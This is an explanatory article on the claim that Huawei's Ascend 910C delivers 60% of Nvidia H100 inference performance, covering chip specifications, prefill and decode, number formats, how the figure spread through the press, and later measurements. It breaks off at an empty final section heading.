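# The claim that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 60% of Nvidia H100 inference performance

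## The two chips and what inference performance means

The Ascend 910C was the Chinese company Huawei's flagship AI processor of 2024, and the H100 is an AI processor from the US company Nvidia. The claim is that the 910C delivers 60% of the H100's performance in inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributed the claim to researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The claim does not cover training, in which many chips spend weeks computing a model's internal weights from data.

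A figure like 60% depends on the test as much as on the chips. The same two processors can perform similarly on one job and very differently on another, because of how they are built and what happens between a user's question and the answer.

### The H100 and the 910C

Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. Its core is a single piece of silicon, called a die, which measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors, according to the launch post by NVIDIA (2022). In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 was about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100. When the 60% claim appeared, US export rules barred sales of the H100 to China. Nvidia had made a substitute, the H800, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* describes as an H100 pared down for export to China.

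The H100 probably became the yardstick for Chinese chips in large part because of the ban, since the gap between them gave a rough idea of what the rules withheld. It was also convenient because engineers had published results for DeepSeek's models on H100s and H800s. But the H100 was no longer the most advanced chip. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put a single 910C at about one third of the performance of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.

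Huawei built the 910C from two compute dies in one package. TrendForce (2025), citing Reuters, describes them as two chips of Huawei's previous model, the 910B. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written by Huawei's own engineers, gives the fullest account. It describes two identical dies, each with 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and 64 GB of memory. Each die reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), but the link between the dies carries only 0.27 TB/s in each direction. The package is therefore not quite equivalent to one chip of twice the size, and in Huawei's tests the software treats each die as a separate device.

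The Ascend 910C is a Chinese design, but Patel and colleagues report that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made most of its dies and that Samsung supplied memory. They also report that Huawei obtained the TSMC dies through another company despite US sanctions.

Nvidia's February 2023 data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillions of floating-point operations per second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format. An asterisk marks this as the speed "with sparsity", a feature that skips part of the arithmetic when a model's weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary, "dense" arithmetic runs at half that speed, so comparing Huawei's dense figure with Nvidia's headline figure halves the 910C's apparent speed relative to the H100. The data sheet also covers two versions of the H100. The SXM version reads memory at 3.35 TB/s and the PCIe card at 2 TB/s. The table uses the SXM version and dense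 speeds throughout.

The widely cited figure for the 910C is about 800 TFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives this figure along with 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

| | Nvidia H100 (SXM), data sheet | Ascend 910C package, Huawei's 2025 paper | Ascend 910C package, outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 989.5 TFLOP/s | 752 TFLOP/s | up to 800 TFLOP/s |
| 8-bit speed | 1,979 trillion operations/s | about 1,500 trillion operations/s (derived) | – |
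| Memory size | 80 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| 8-bit formats | FP8 and INT8 | INT8 | INT8 |

The 910C's peak 8-bit speed can be calculated from the efficiency results in Huawei's paper. Zuo and colleagues report 6,688 tokens per second, or 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOP/s, which implies a peak of about 1,500 TFLOP/s, twice the BF16 speed.

Huawei and the outside estimate agree on memory but differ by about 6% on speed, probably because of the number of working cores. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calculates a 910B's peak speed by multiplying 8,704 operations per core per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. With 24 cores at 1.8 gigahertz, the formula gives 376 TFLOP/s, which matches Huawei's figure for one die of the 910C. The fastest 910B on CSET's list reaches 400 TFLOP/s, apparently with 25 cores,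 and two dies at that speed would reach the outside estimate of 800. If Huawei calculates the 910C's peak the way CSET found for the 910B, its figure is also slightly generous compared with Nvidia's figures in the table, because it includes the vector units as well as the matrix units, while Nvidia's include only the matrix units.

Confusing a die with a package matters far more here than a 6% gap. TrendForce relayed reports that put the 910C at 320 TFLOP/s, which is less than one of its two dies delivers and matches the figure for the original Ascend 910 of 2019. CSET noticed that Huawei's documents for the 910C first listed 50 cores and later 24, and concluded that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of a 910B. But Huawei's paper lists 24 matrix cores per die, so the later documents may have described only one of the two dies.

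### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference begins with prefill, the stage that processes the prompt. Because the whole prompt is available at the start, the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and a store of intermediate results called the key-value cache, so the chip doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each new token.

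Decode, the stage that generates the rest of the output, produces one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. At every step, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the user's cache again, and it does very little arithmetic with them.

A rough calculation shows that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. It uses the peak speeds in Huawei's column for a model with 30 billion one-byte weights, assuming two operations per weight per token. In prefill, a prompt of 4,096 tokens needs about 246 trillion operations, or 0.16 seconds of arithmetic, while fetching the weights takes under 0.01 seconds. In decode, one token needs 0.04 milliseconds of arithmetic, but fetching the weights still takes 9.4 milliseconds. Real chips fall short of both peaks, but these differences are too large for that to change which step is slower.

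Huawei has since designed separate chips for prefill and decode. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) announced two successors to the 910C that share a die but differ in memory. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT, for decode and training, has 4 TB/s. A chip's performance as a percentage of an H100's can thus be quite different in prefill and decode, so a single figure for "inference" has to blend the two or leave one out.

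Operators batch decode requests from many users, so the chip fetches the weights once and uses them to advance each conversation by one token. In the example above, a single user gets about 107 tokens per second. If 32 users share the chip, each with half a gigabyte of cache, a step takes 14.4 milliseconds. The chip then produces about 2,200 tokens per second in total, roughly 20 times as many, but each user's rate falls to 70.

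Throughput equals batch size, the number of conversations served at once, divided by the time per token. Zuo and colleagues measured it on the 910C with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. When they allowed up to 50 milliseconds per token, each package served 96 conversations at once and produced 1,943 tokens per second. When they tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, the batch shrank to 8 and throughput fell to 538. With the limit back at 50 milliseconds and prompts of 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, the caches took up less memory, so the batch grew to 128 and throughput reached 2,733. Throughput therefore varied fivefold with the same chip, model and software. A tester who held one chip to a strict time limit and another to a loose one could greatly change the measured ratio between them.

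R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, far more than either chip can hold. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the chips that hold those subnetworks must constantly exchange data. Huawei spread the decode stage over 160 packages. A "per chip" result from such a system is the total divided by the number of chips, so it partly measures the network between them.

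### Number formats and software

The 16-bit and 8-bit rows of the table describe the same hardware. An 8-bit weight takes up half the space of a 16-bit one, so it takes half the time to fetch, and the arithmetic runs twice as fast. In the example above, moving from 8 bits to 16 would cut a single user's speed from 107 tokens per second to about 53.

FP8 and INT8 both use 8 bits but represent numbers differently, so they are not interchangeable. FP8 is a floating-point format that uses some of its bits for an exponent, which lets it represent both very small and fairly large values. INT8 values are evenly spaced, so engineers must choose a scale for each group of numbers, and a few extreme values can reduce the precision of the rest. The H100 supports both formats, but the 910C lacks FP8, which, according to Xu, arrives only with the Ascend 950.

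This matters for any test with DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek designed them to use FP8. An H100 can run them in FP8. To run them on a 910C, engineers can either expand the weights to BF16, which loses the advantage of 8 bits, or convert the model to INT8. Zuo and colleagues chose INT8. They searched for the best scales, smoothed out extreme values and kept the most sensitive operations at higher precision. The converted R1 scored close to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks (90.82 against 91.05 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge). The conversion can work well, but it takes extra engineering work, and without it a 910C running BF16 compares much less favorably with an H100 running FP8.

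Inference performance also depends on software. Nvidia's programming layer, CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, connect the chip to frameworks such as PyTorch, in which developers write models. Both supply kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A poor kernel leaves much of the chip idle. With tuned INT8 kernels, Zuo and colleagues reached 77% to 83% of a die's peak speed in matrix multiplication.

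Other gains came from reorganizing the work, which required no new hardware. Splitting each batch in two, so that one half computes while the other exchanges data, raised prefill throughput by 23% to 31%. Having the model predict one token ahead and then check the prediction raised decode throughput by 6% to 49%, depending on the batch size. The decode figures assume that 70% of the predictions are correct.

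Huawei started out behind in software. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* notes that users mainly blamed software for the earlier Ascend chips' disappointing results, though it adds that inference needs less extensive software support than training. The software was also changing quickly when the claim was made. Xu recalled that Huawei's teams worked from January to the end of April 2025 to make inference on the 910B and 910C keep up with demand for DeepSeek's models, so any figure from early February 2025 dates from partway through that work.

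### What "X% of an H100" has to state

Nvidia's own marketing shows that a short performance claim can specify its test conditions and still mislead. On its current product page, Nvidia cites tests from April 2026 in which an H100 running the serving software vLLM served the model GPT-OSS-120B for about $0.09 per million tokens, at 66 tokens per second per user. Nvidia compares this with $0.02 on a newer chip, the B200. But the B200 ran different software and served each user more slowly, at 55 tokens per second, so the chip alone does not account for the roughly 4.5-fold difference in cost.

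To interpret a percentage of H100 inference performance, readers need to know whether it applies to prefill or decode, along with the following details for both chips. The values in brackets come from Huawei's decode test of the 910C.

- The model (DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion weights).
- The number format (INT8, with some operations at higher precision).
- The length of prompt and answer (4,096 and 256 tokens).
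- The batch size (96 conversations per package).
- The latency limit (50 milliseconds per token).
- The number of chips (160 packages).
- The software and its version (CANN and a serving engine from Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow; the description of the test setup gives no version numbers).
- The unit, die or package (the package for throughput, although the same paper tests single operations on one die).

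## Where the 60% figure came from and how it spread

The 60% figure probably came from an X post by Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the US cloud company Hyperbolic, who credited it to unnamed developers. The news reports that made it famous credited DeepSeek instead. Those reports trace back to one article by AGI Hunt, an account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. DeepSeek does not appear to have published any test supporting the figure.

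### The rumor about DeepSeek's chips

The figure's spread began with a claim about which chips DeepSeek used, rather than their speed. On January 27, 2025, Huawei announced that its cloud platform offered a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one. Huawei had adapted it for Ascend chips but did not specify which ones. The next day Alexander Doria, a language-model enthusiast, posted on X that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800 but was running inference on the 910C.

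TechPowerUp's *Reports Suggest DeepSeek Running Inference on Huawei Ascend 910C AI GPUs* (2025) quoted the post a day later. A reader objected in the comments that the picture Doria based the claim on covered only the distilled models, some small enough to run on a smartphone. If so, Doria may have mistaken a list of models on Huawei's cloud for evidence about DeepSeek's own servers. DeepSeek had released R1's weights, so any cloud company could offer the model without DeepSeek's involvement.

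Coverage soon dropped the caveats. Zuhair's *DeepSeek R1 Is Reportedly Running Inference On Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chips*, on the hardware site Wccftech, kept "reportedly" and named Doria as the source. TweakTown's *DeepSeek R1 was trained on NVIDIA H800 AI GPUs, inferencing is done* kept "reportedly" in the text but dropped it from the headline. Within days TechPowerUp stated as fact that DeepSeek "serves its chat app on the Huawei Ascend 910C", citing its own earlier reporting. Cyber Security News' *DeepSeek AI is Now Powering With Huawei Ascend 910C Chip* presented the rumor as an announcement by DeepSeek.

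Doria may still have been right about the chip. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from August 2026, reports that DeepSeek has run its models on 910Cs by converting them to INT8, but this does not show what DeepSeek was using in January 2025. Neither Doria's quoted post nor Zuhair's article on it gave a performance figure.

### Jin's post and AGI Hunt's article

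Commenting on Huawei's R1 service, Jin suggested that it might run on the 910C and wrote that, "from developers experience", the chip's inference performance reached 60% of the H100's. He continued, "With hand-written CUNN kernels and optimizations, the performance is higher."

This claim is weaker than the one that later circulated. "Developers experience" could mean a careful benchmark or a general impression, and Jin did not say who the developers were. He also presented 60% as a starting point that better software would raise.

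AGI Hunt's article followed in early February. The closest English version appears to be Rahul S's forum post *Huawei Ascend 910C offers 60% of Nvidia H100 performance*, which credits "HC", apparently the news site Huawei Central. According to the post, the DeepSeek team had "reportedly verified" the 60% figure and found the chip "unexpectedly good" at inference. The post also says that handwritten "CUNN" kernels could improve performance further, that DeepSeek's models had supported Huawei's chips from day one, and that one line of code was enough to convert CUDA to "CUNN".

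Jin and AGI Hunt both misspell CANN, the name of Huawei's software, in the same remark about handwritten kernels. This suggests that AGI Hunt took the figure from Jin or that both used the same source. Jin was discussing an announcement from late January, so his post probably came first. If he was translating a Chinese post that AGI Hunt also used, the developers behind the number are still unknown.

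AGI Hunt evidently knew of Jin. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei's Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100's Inference* repeats a warning from AGI Hunt's article that Chinese chips still struggle with reliability in long training runs, and attributes it to "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". Tom's Hardware also calls him that.

But Jin worked at Hyperbolic, a company that buys unused time on other people's GPUs and sells it to small AI companies. Hyperbolic (2024) introduced him as its co-founder and chief technology officer in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in December that he and Jasper Zhang had founded the company in 2022.

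The mistake about Jin's employer would explain how his remark came to be reported as a DeepSeek finding, since anyone who believed he worked there could easily read "developers" as his colleagues. TrendForce attributes the DeepSeek affiliation to AGI Hunt, but it also drew on Tom's Hardware, so either outlet could have introduced the mistake. DeepSeek engineers may still have given Jin the number privately. In that case the 60% would be secondhand, and Jin does not mention DeepSeek as its source in the quoted remarks.

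### How news sites retold the claim

Wccftech and Tom's Hardware brought the figure into the English-language technology press. In *Huawei's Upcoming Ascend 910C AI Chip Could Trigger Another Market Sell-Off*, Zuhair attributed a "60% equivalence" to "Chinese media sources" and did not mention a DeepSeek test. He also wrote that Huawei had supported DeepSeek's models since day one, reversing the version Rahul S posted, in which DeepSeek's models had supported Huawei's chips.

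Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware went further, crediting the 60% to "researchers from DeepSeek" and writing that "testing by DeepSeek" had shown the chip exceeding expectations. His article contains all the main elements of the story, including the gains available from "CUNN" kernels, the easy conversion from CUDA and the weakness in training. DevX's *DeepSeek highlights potential of Huawei Ascend 910C* repeated both the attribution to DeepSeek's researchers and the misspelling "CUNN".

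TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, cited Wccftech and Tom's Hardware and noted that both relied on AGI Hunt, so all three sites had the same source for the claim. All three also reported that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made the chip's compute dies, although most of the dies came from TSMC.

Themis Qi cited AGI Hunt directly in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. She wrote that DeepSeek had "reportedly proven" that the 910C delivered 60% of the H100's performance, then put it at "up to 60 percent" in the next sentence. A longer version of her article refers to "reasoning tasks" instead of inference. The Chinese word *tuili* can mean either, so this was probably a translation error, which suggests that someone at the newspaper worked from a Chinese text. Because R1 is a reasoning model, a reader could mistake the 60% for a score on logic or mathematics problems.

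The longer version also says DeepSeek believes that Huawei's chip is "progressing rapidly" despite US restrictions, an opinion that may not have been DeepSeek's. Shilov wrote a very similar sentence in his article as his own comment on the result. Qi may have borrowed it from him, or both may have adapted a passage from AGI Hunt.

### What the reports leave out

None of these accounts describes a test that another engineer could repeat. They do not specify whether the 60% applies to prefill, decode or a mixture of the two, or whether "910C" means a die or a package. They also omit the number format, prompt and answer lengths, batch size, latency limit and number of chips.

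Rahul S's post says only that the result was "in DeepSeek AI models", which could mean anything from a small distilled model to the full R1. A distilled model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on either chip. At 8 bits, the full R1 needs at least nine H100s or six 910C packages, not counting the caches, so the network connecting them would also affect the result.

The number format could matter just as much. Suppose the developers ran a model in BF16 on both chips and got 60%. If they then switched only the H100 to FP8, it could run up to twice as fast, and the ratio could fall as low as 30%. If they had already used FP8 on the H100 and INT8 on the 910C, 60% would be a much better result for Huawei.

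The reports give two differing hints about the software. Easy conversion means a program written for Nvidia's chips will run on Huawei's with few changes, but it may not run fast. Jin's wording implies that developers got 60% without such kernels, or at least without all the tuning they could have done. Neither he nor the news reports give a software version or a figure for the higher performance.

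The reports also do not say which version of the H100 the testers used, or whether they had one at all. Given the US ban on selling the chip to China, they could have compared their own 910C measurements with someone else's published H100 results, obtained under different conditions.

### What DeepSeek has and has not published

In xpu.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void*, the chip analyst Joseph Byrne attributes the 60% figure to "since-deleted DeepSeek reports" and adds that details are unavailable. He does not identify the reports or say who deleted them. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce do not mention a deletion or quote a DeepSeek document. Byrne may have seen something they missed, or he may have followed a dead link to a post or article about DeepSeek. His remark is too vague to establish that DeepSeek ran a test.

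Huawei itself made a more favorable performance claim at about the same time. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei's cloud unit and the Beijing company SiliconFlow were offering R1 and V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, on Ascend chips. Huawei said the models performed as well as DeepSeek models running on "global premium" GPUs. This does not contradict the 60% figure, because a cloud service can make up for slower chips by using more of them. According to TechPowerUp, SiliconFlow's service ran on the older 910B rather than the 910C.

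DeepSeek's support for Ascend software is much better documented. Its experimental model V3.2-Exp worked with Ascend and CANN from the day it was released in September 2025. Tom's Hardware described it as one of the first releases from a major Chinese company that was apparently optimized at launch for software other than CUDA. This support made the model easier to deploy on Huawei's chips, but it did not show how fast a 910C was compared with an H100.

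On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of the software tools it uses to run its models, including DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication, and DeepEP, for moving data between chips in mixture-of-experts models. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the release as part of an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek can buy, and DeepSeek supplies the models and engineering that make the hardware useful.

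Two months later, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve a model called V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. This time it also published operating figures. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they covered two hours of traffic on December 1, with an average of about 98,000 input tokens per request and a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token. These figures are far more informative than a bare percentage because the model, chip, prompt length and waiting time are stated. However, they are for the Ascend 950, so they cannot confirm a claim about the 910C.

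The closest thing to a comparison with Nvidia from DeepSeek also concerns newer hardware. Tech Buzz China discusses an estimate by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, that about four Ascend chips match one Nvidia Blackwell chip. In answers to investors, Liang mentioned the 950 series, not the 910C.

DeepSeek's silence on the 60% figure is only weak evidence against it, because the company does not always disclose its hardware. In a 2026 analysis of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, Hugging Face noted that DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports had not disclosed any training on Ascend, although the company was widely reported to have done some. DeepSeek could have tested the 910C for inference and kept the results private, but then the only public sources for the figure would be Jin's remark and AGI Hunt's article.

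### From a developer's remark to a background fact

The table shows how each account described the figure and where it said the number came from.

| Account | Stated source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jin's post on X | "developers experience" | 60%, higher with handwritten kernels |
| Rahul S | A report about DeepSeek's team | 60%, "if accurate" |
| Zuhair, Wccftech | "Chinese media sources" | "60% equivalence" |
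| Tom's Hardware, February 2025 | "researchers from DeepSeek" | 60% |
| TrendForce, February 2025 | Wccftech and Tom's Hardware, citing AGI Hunt | 60% |
| Qi, The Standard | AGI Hunt | 60%, then "up to 60 percent" |
| TrendForce, April 2025 | Unnamed reports | 60–70% |
| xpu.pub | "Since-deleted DeepSeek reports" | 60% |

Shilov had already dropped most of the hedges when Qi wrote "reportedly" and "up to", so the hedging did not fade steadily from one writer to the next. Qi's "up to 60 percent" also changed the meaning of Jin's claim, because it presented a result that tuning could improve as a maximum. Later writers who used a plain 60% left out both the doubt about the source and whether the number was a minimum or a maximum.

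By April 2025 the figure had also grown to 60–70% in reports that TrendForce relayed in an article about Huawei machines sold with DeepSeek's models installed. The same article gave the 910C an implausibly low peak speed of 320 TFLOP/s, about a third of the H100's, and cited Reuters for the claim that the 910C matches the H100.

In June 2026 the figure reappeared in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Luke James wrote that the 910C had "returned roughly 60%" of an H100's inference performance in "earlier DeepSeek testing", but he gave no source for the test and did not mention that anyone had doubted the figure. The article was mainly about a claim from Shenzhen that a team including Huawei had used at least 1,000 910Cs for post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training. James was skeptical of that claim because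 it came without benchmarks or a comparison with Nvidia hardware, and because DeepSeek had not commented.

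## What specifications and later measurements say about the figure

The specifications of the two chips make 60% plausible, but several different kinds of test could produce that figure. In the most detailed later measurements, which Huawei published in June 2025, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's performance with DeepSeek-R1. But Huawei tuned its own system heavily and took the Nvidia results from other people's tests. No independent engineer appears to have published a direct comparison of the two chips.

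### What the specifications allow

The 910C's peak BF16 speed is 81% of the H100's (800 against 989.5 TFLOP/s), or 76% using Huawei's own figure of 752. Its memory bandwidth is 96% of the H100's (3.2 against 3.35 TB/s). If both chips came equally close to their peaks, the 910C would reach about 81% of the H100's performance in prefill, which is limited by arithmetic speed, and 96% in decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

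A score of 60% would mean that the 910C had lower utilization (the share of its peak that a chip reaches) than the H100. To score 60% in prefill, the 910C would need about 74% of the H100's utilization (60 divided by 81). In decode it would need 63%. For example, if the H100 reached 60% of its peak in prefill, the 910C would have to reach about 45%. A gap of that size would not be surprising given the state of Huawei's software in early 2025.

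If the H100 runs a model in FP8 while the 910C runs it in BF16, the prefill ratio falls to about 40% and the decode ratio to about 48%. To reach 60%, the 910C would then have to use its hardware much more efficiently than the H100 does, which is unlikely unless the H100 was running poor software.

Counting one die instead of the whole package also halves the ratio, so a package that reaches 60% would appear to reach only 30%. A tester could easily make this mistake because Huawei's software can treat each die as a separate device.

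| Comparison | Prefill ratio at equal utilization | Decode ratio at equal utilization | Utilization needed for 60%, relative to the H100's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package, same number of bits on both chips | 81% | 96% | 74% in prefill, 63% in decode |
| Package in BF16, H100 in FP8 | 40% | 48% | 148% in prefill, 126% in decode |
| One die, same number of bits on both chips | 40% | 48% | 148% in prefill, 126% in decode |
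| One die in BF16, H100 in FP8 | 20% | 24% | 297% in prefill, 251% in decode |

The 910C's larger memory can instead raise the ratio. For example, if a model has 70 billion one-byte weights and each conversation needs half a gigabyte of cache, one H100 has room for 20 conversations after loading the weights, and one 910C package has room for 116. At peak bandwidth, the H100 would produce about 840 tokens per second and the 910C about 2,900, or roughly 350% as many. But splitting the model over two H100s would make room for 180 conversations in total, and each H100 would produce about 3,770 tokens per second. The 910C would then produce 77% as many tokens per second as each H100.

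The original 60% figure is consistent with a test of prefill, decode or both in which the two chips used number formats of the same bit width and the 910C ran mediocre software.

### Two apparent confirmations

If the 910C's peak BF16 speed is 752 or 800 TFLOP/s, Joseph Byrne was wrong to write in his xpu.pub article that 60% is in line with the two chips' relative peak speeds. A ratio of 60% would require a 910C peak of about 594 TFLOP/s.

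Byrne may have had a lower peak in mind. He estimated that the 910B was about 25% faster than the original Ascend 910 and described the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the original chip at 256 TFLOP/s. From that figure, Byrne's reasoning gives 320 TFLOP/s for the 910B and 640 for the 910C, which is 65% of the H100's peak. But the paper lists 379 for each 910C die, or 758 for the package, which is 77% of the H100's peak.

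Even an exact match would not have confirmed the claim, because the ratio of peak speeds predicts inference performance only when arithmetic is the bottleneck and both chips reach the same utilization. Byrne cautioned that the H100 can also run FP8 at twice the speed.

The number 320 also appears in TrendForce's April 2025 article *Decoding Huawei’s DeepSeek All-in-One Machine*, which put the 910C at 60–70% of an H100. TrendForce took both numbers from TechNews, which cited the Chinese site 53AI. The two numbers are inconsistent if 320 is the speed of the whole package, because the 910C would then need about twice the H100's utilization to reach 60–70% of its prefill performance.

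They do fit if 320 was the speed of one die. Two such dies would have 65% of the H100's peak, in the middle of the reported range. In that case, someone may have calculated 60–70% from specifications without running a test. The article also gives 60–70% as the cost saving over Nvidia hardware, so someone may have copied the range from one claim to the other.

### Huawei's results with DeepSeek-R1

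Zuo and colleagues used 160 packages for decode, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, and another 96, in six groups of 16, for prefill. The decode packages belonged to a CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system that connects 384 packages over a very fast network.

The paper compares the results with published figures for Nvidia chips, some from DeepSeek's own H800s and others from H100s running SGLang, an open-source serving program. The H800 is close to an H100 for this purpose. Zuo and colleagues use the same peak speed for both, and *SMC-AI* (2026) lists the H800's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s, the same as the H100's.

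| Test | Tokens per second per chip | 910C's throughput as a share of this | Tokens per second per TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prefill** | | | |
| 910C | 5,655 | – | 3.76 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 90% | 3.18 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service | 4,026 | 140% | 2.03 |
| **Prefill, ideal or near-ideal load balance** | | | |
| 910C | 6,688 | – | 4.45 |
| H100, SGLang | 7,417 | 90% | 3.75 |
| H800, DeepSeek's profiling test | 7,839 | 85% | 3.96 |
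| **Decode** | | | |
| 910C | 1,943 | – | 1.29 |
| H100, SGLang | 2,172 | 89% | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service | 1,850 | 105% | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's profiling test | 2,325 | 84% | 1.17 |

The 910C produced about 90% as many tokens as the H100 in both stages. It beat only the averages from DeepSeek's deployed service, which is a weak comparison because demand on a live service is uneven. The 910C's measured prefill figure was 5,655. The 6,688 in the paper's summary is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly among R1's subnetworks.

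The decode tests also differed slightly in speed per user. Each H100 served 128 conversations at about 55.6 milliseconds per token, while each 910C served 96 at 49.4. Holding the H100s to Huawei's limit on time per token would probably have required smaller batches and lowered their throughput, slightly raising the 910C's performance relative to the H100.

Although the H100 produced more tokens, Zuo and colleagues describe their system as more efficient because they divide throughput by each chip's peak 8-bit speed, which is 1,504 TFLOP/s for the 910C and 1,979 for the H100. The 910C delivered 90% of the H100's prefill throughput with 76% of its peak speed, so its throughput per peak TFLOP/s was 18% higher. This shows that Huawei's software made good use of the arithmetic units, but a buyer deciding how many chips to order needs the raw throughput.

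Dividing by arithmetic speed is also an odd way to compare decode performance, which usually depends more on memory bandwidth. Per TB/s of bandwidth, the 910C produced about 607 tokens per second and the H100 about 648, which puts the H100 ahead again.

Tom's Hardware reported the efficiency figures under a headline about a claim to "outperform Nvidia processors". It also quoted a Huawei scientist who said the company had published the paper "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem" in Chinese chips. Huawei therefore had a reason to present the results favorably. It ran the 910C tests on its own cloud, using software it had optimized with SiliconFlow, and did not test Nvidia's chips under the same conditions.

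The paper's tests of single operations give slightly lower ratios. In R1's attention mechanism, one 910C die reached 65.4% of its peak arithmetic speed, compared with 66.7% for an H800. When memory was the bottleneck, the die reached 84.1% of its peak bandwidth, compared with 89.6% for the H800. With well-tuned code, the 910C therefore comes almost as close to its peak as the H800 does. If two dies do twice the work of one, a 910C package has about 75% of the H800's speed in the arithmetic test and 90% in the memory test.

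The network accounts for some of the overall result. With work spread over eight devices, collecting the outputs of R1's subnetworks took 118 microseconds on Huawei's system and 318 on DeepSeek's H800s. With 256 devices, it took 149 and 360 microseconds, respectively. A developer who tried R1 on a couple of ordinary servers in early 2025 would have had neither this network nor Huawei's latest code, and could easily have measured well under 90%.

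### Tests by other engineers

Xue and colleagues tested the 910C for scientific computing at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, one die reached about 324 TFLOP/s, or 85.5% of its peak. If an H100 came equally close to its own peak, the two-die 910C package would have 77% of its speed. Doubling the die's measured speed to 648 TFLOP/s and comparing that with the H100's peak would give 65%. This is close to the claimed 60%, but it is unfair to the 910C because it compares a measured speed with a peak.

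The team also tested multiplying a matrix by a vector, which resembles decode for one user. A 910C die was only modestly faster than a 910B at this, and both have 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. These tests support the specifications, but they do not measure how fast the chip serves a language model.

The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) found that the choice of software could more than double the 910C's throughput. The developers of xLLM, which the Chinese retailer JD.com uses to run language models, compared it with Huawei's MindIE and with vLLM-Ascend, a version of the open-source program vLLM adapted for Huawei's chips. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, prompts and answers of 2,048 tokens, and a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. On the 910C, xLLM produced up to 2.2 times as many tokens as vLLM-Ascend and up to 1.5 times as many as MindIE.

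Running R1 on eight 910Cs, xLLM averaged about 1.4 times MindIE's throughput, while vLLM-Ascend was too slow to meet the latency limit. xLLM's developers had an interest in making it look good, and they did not test an Nvidia chip. But a 2.2-fold difference is enough to turn a score of 90% of an H100 into 41%, so a percentage reported without naming the software is weak evidence of the chip's performance.

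Outside users may get much less from Ascend chips than Huawei's engineers do. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 devices. Yu had to make twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend's code and turn off several features meant to increase speed. With the text-only version, throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. At six, requests piled up and total throughput fell.

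Huawei served 96 conversations per package, but with a different model, software and workload. Yu calls the performance measurements coarse and does not say which version of the 910 the system used. Each device had 64 GB of memory, which matches either a 910B or one die of a 910C. The measurements include no comparison with an H100.

InferenceX, an open-source benchmark from the research company SemiAnalysis, would be a likely place to find a later measurement of the 910C. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) uses it to compare Nvidia and AMD chips. The paper's Huawei analysis looks at how the newer Ascend 950DT overlaps computation with communication.

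Their results also show how quickly an inference measurement can go out of date. On AMD's MI355X, throughput with DeepSeek V4 Pro rose more than 100-fold in less than a month, mainly because engineers replaced slow fallback code with proper kernels. That was an extreme case, since the model had barely worked at first. But even on Nvidia's B200, where the software worked from the start, improvements raised output per megawatt about 1.7-fold in six weeks, which is more than the 1.5-fold gain needed to go from 60% of an H100's performance to 90%.

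### Later statements from Huawei and DeepSeek

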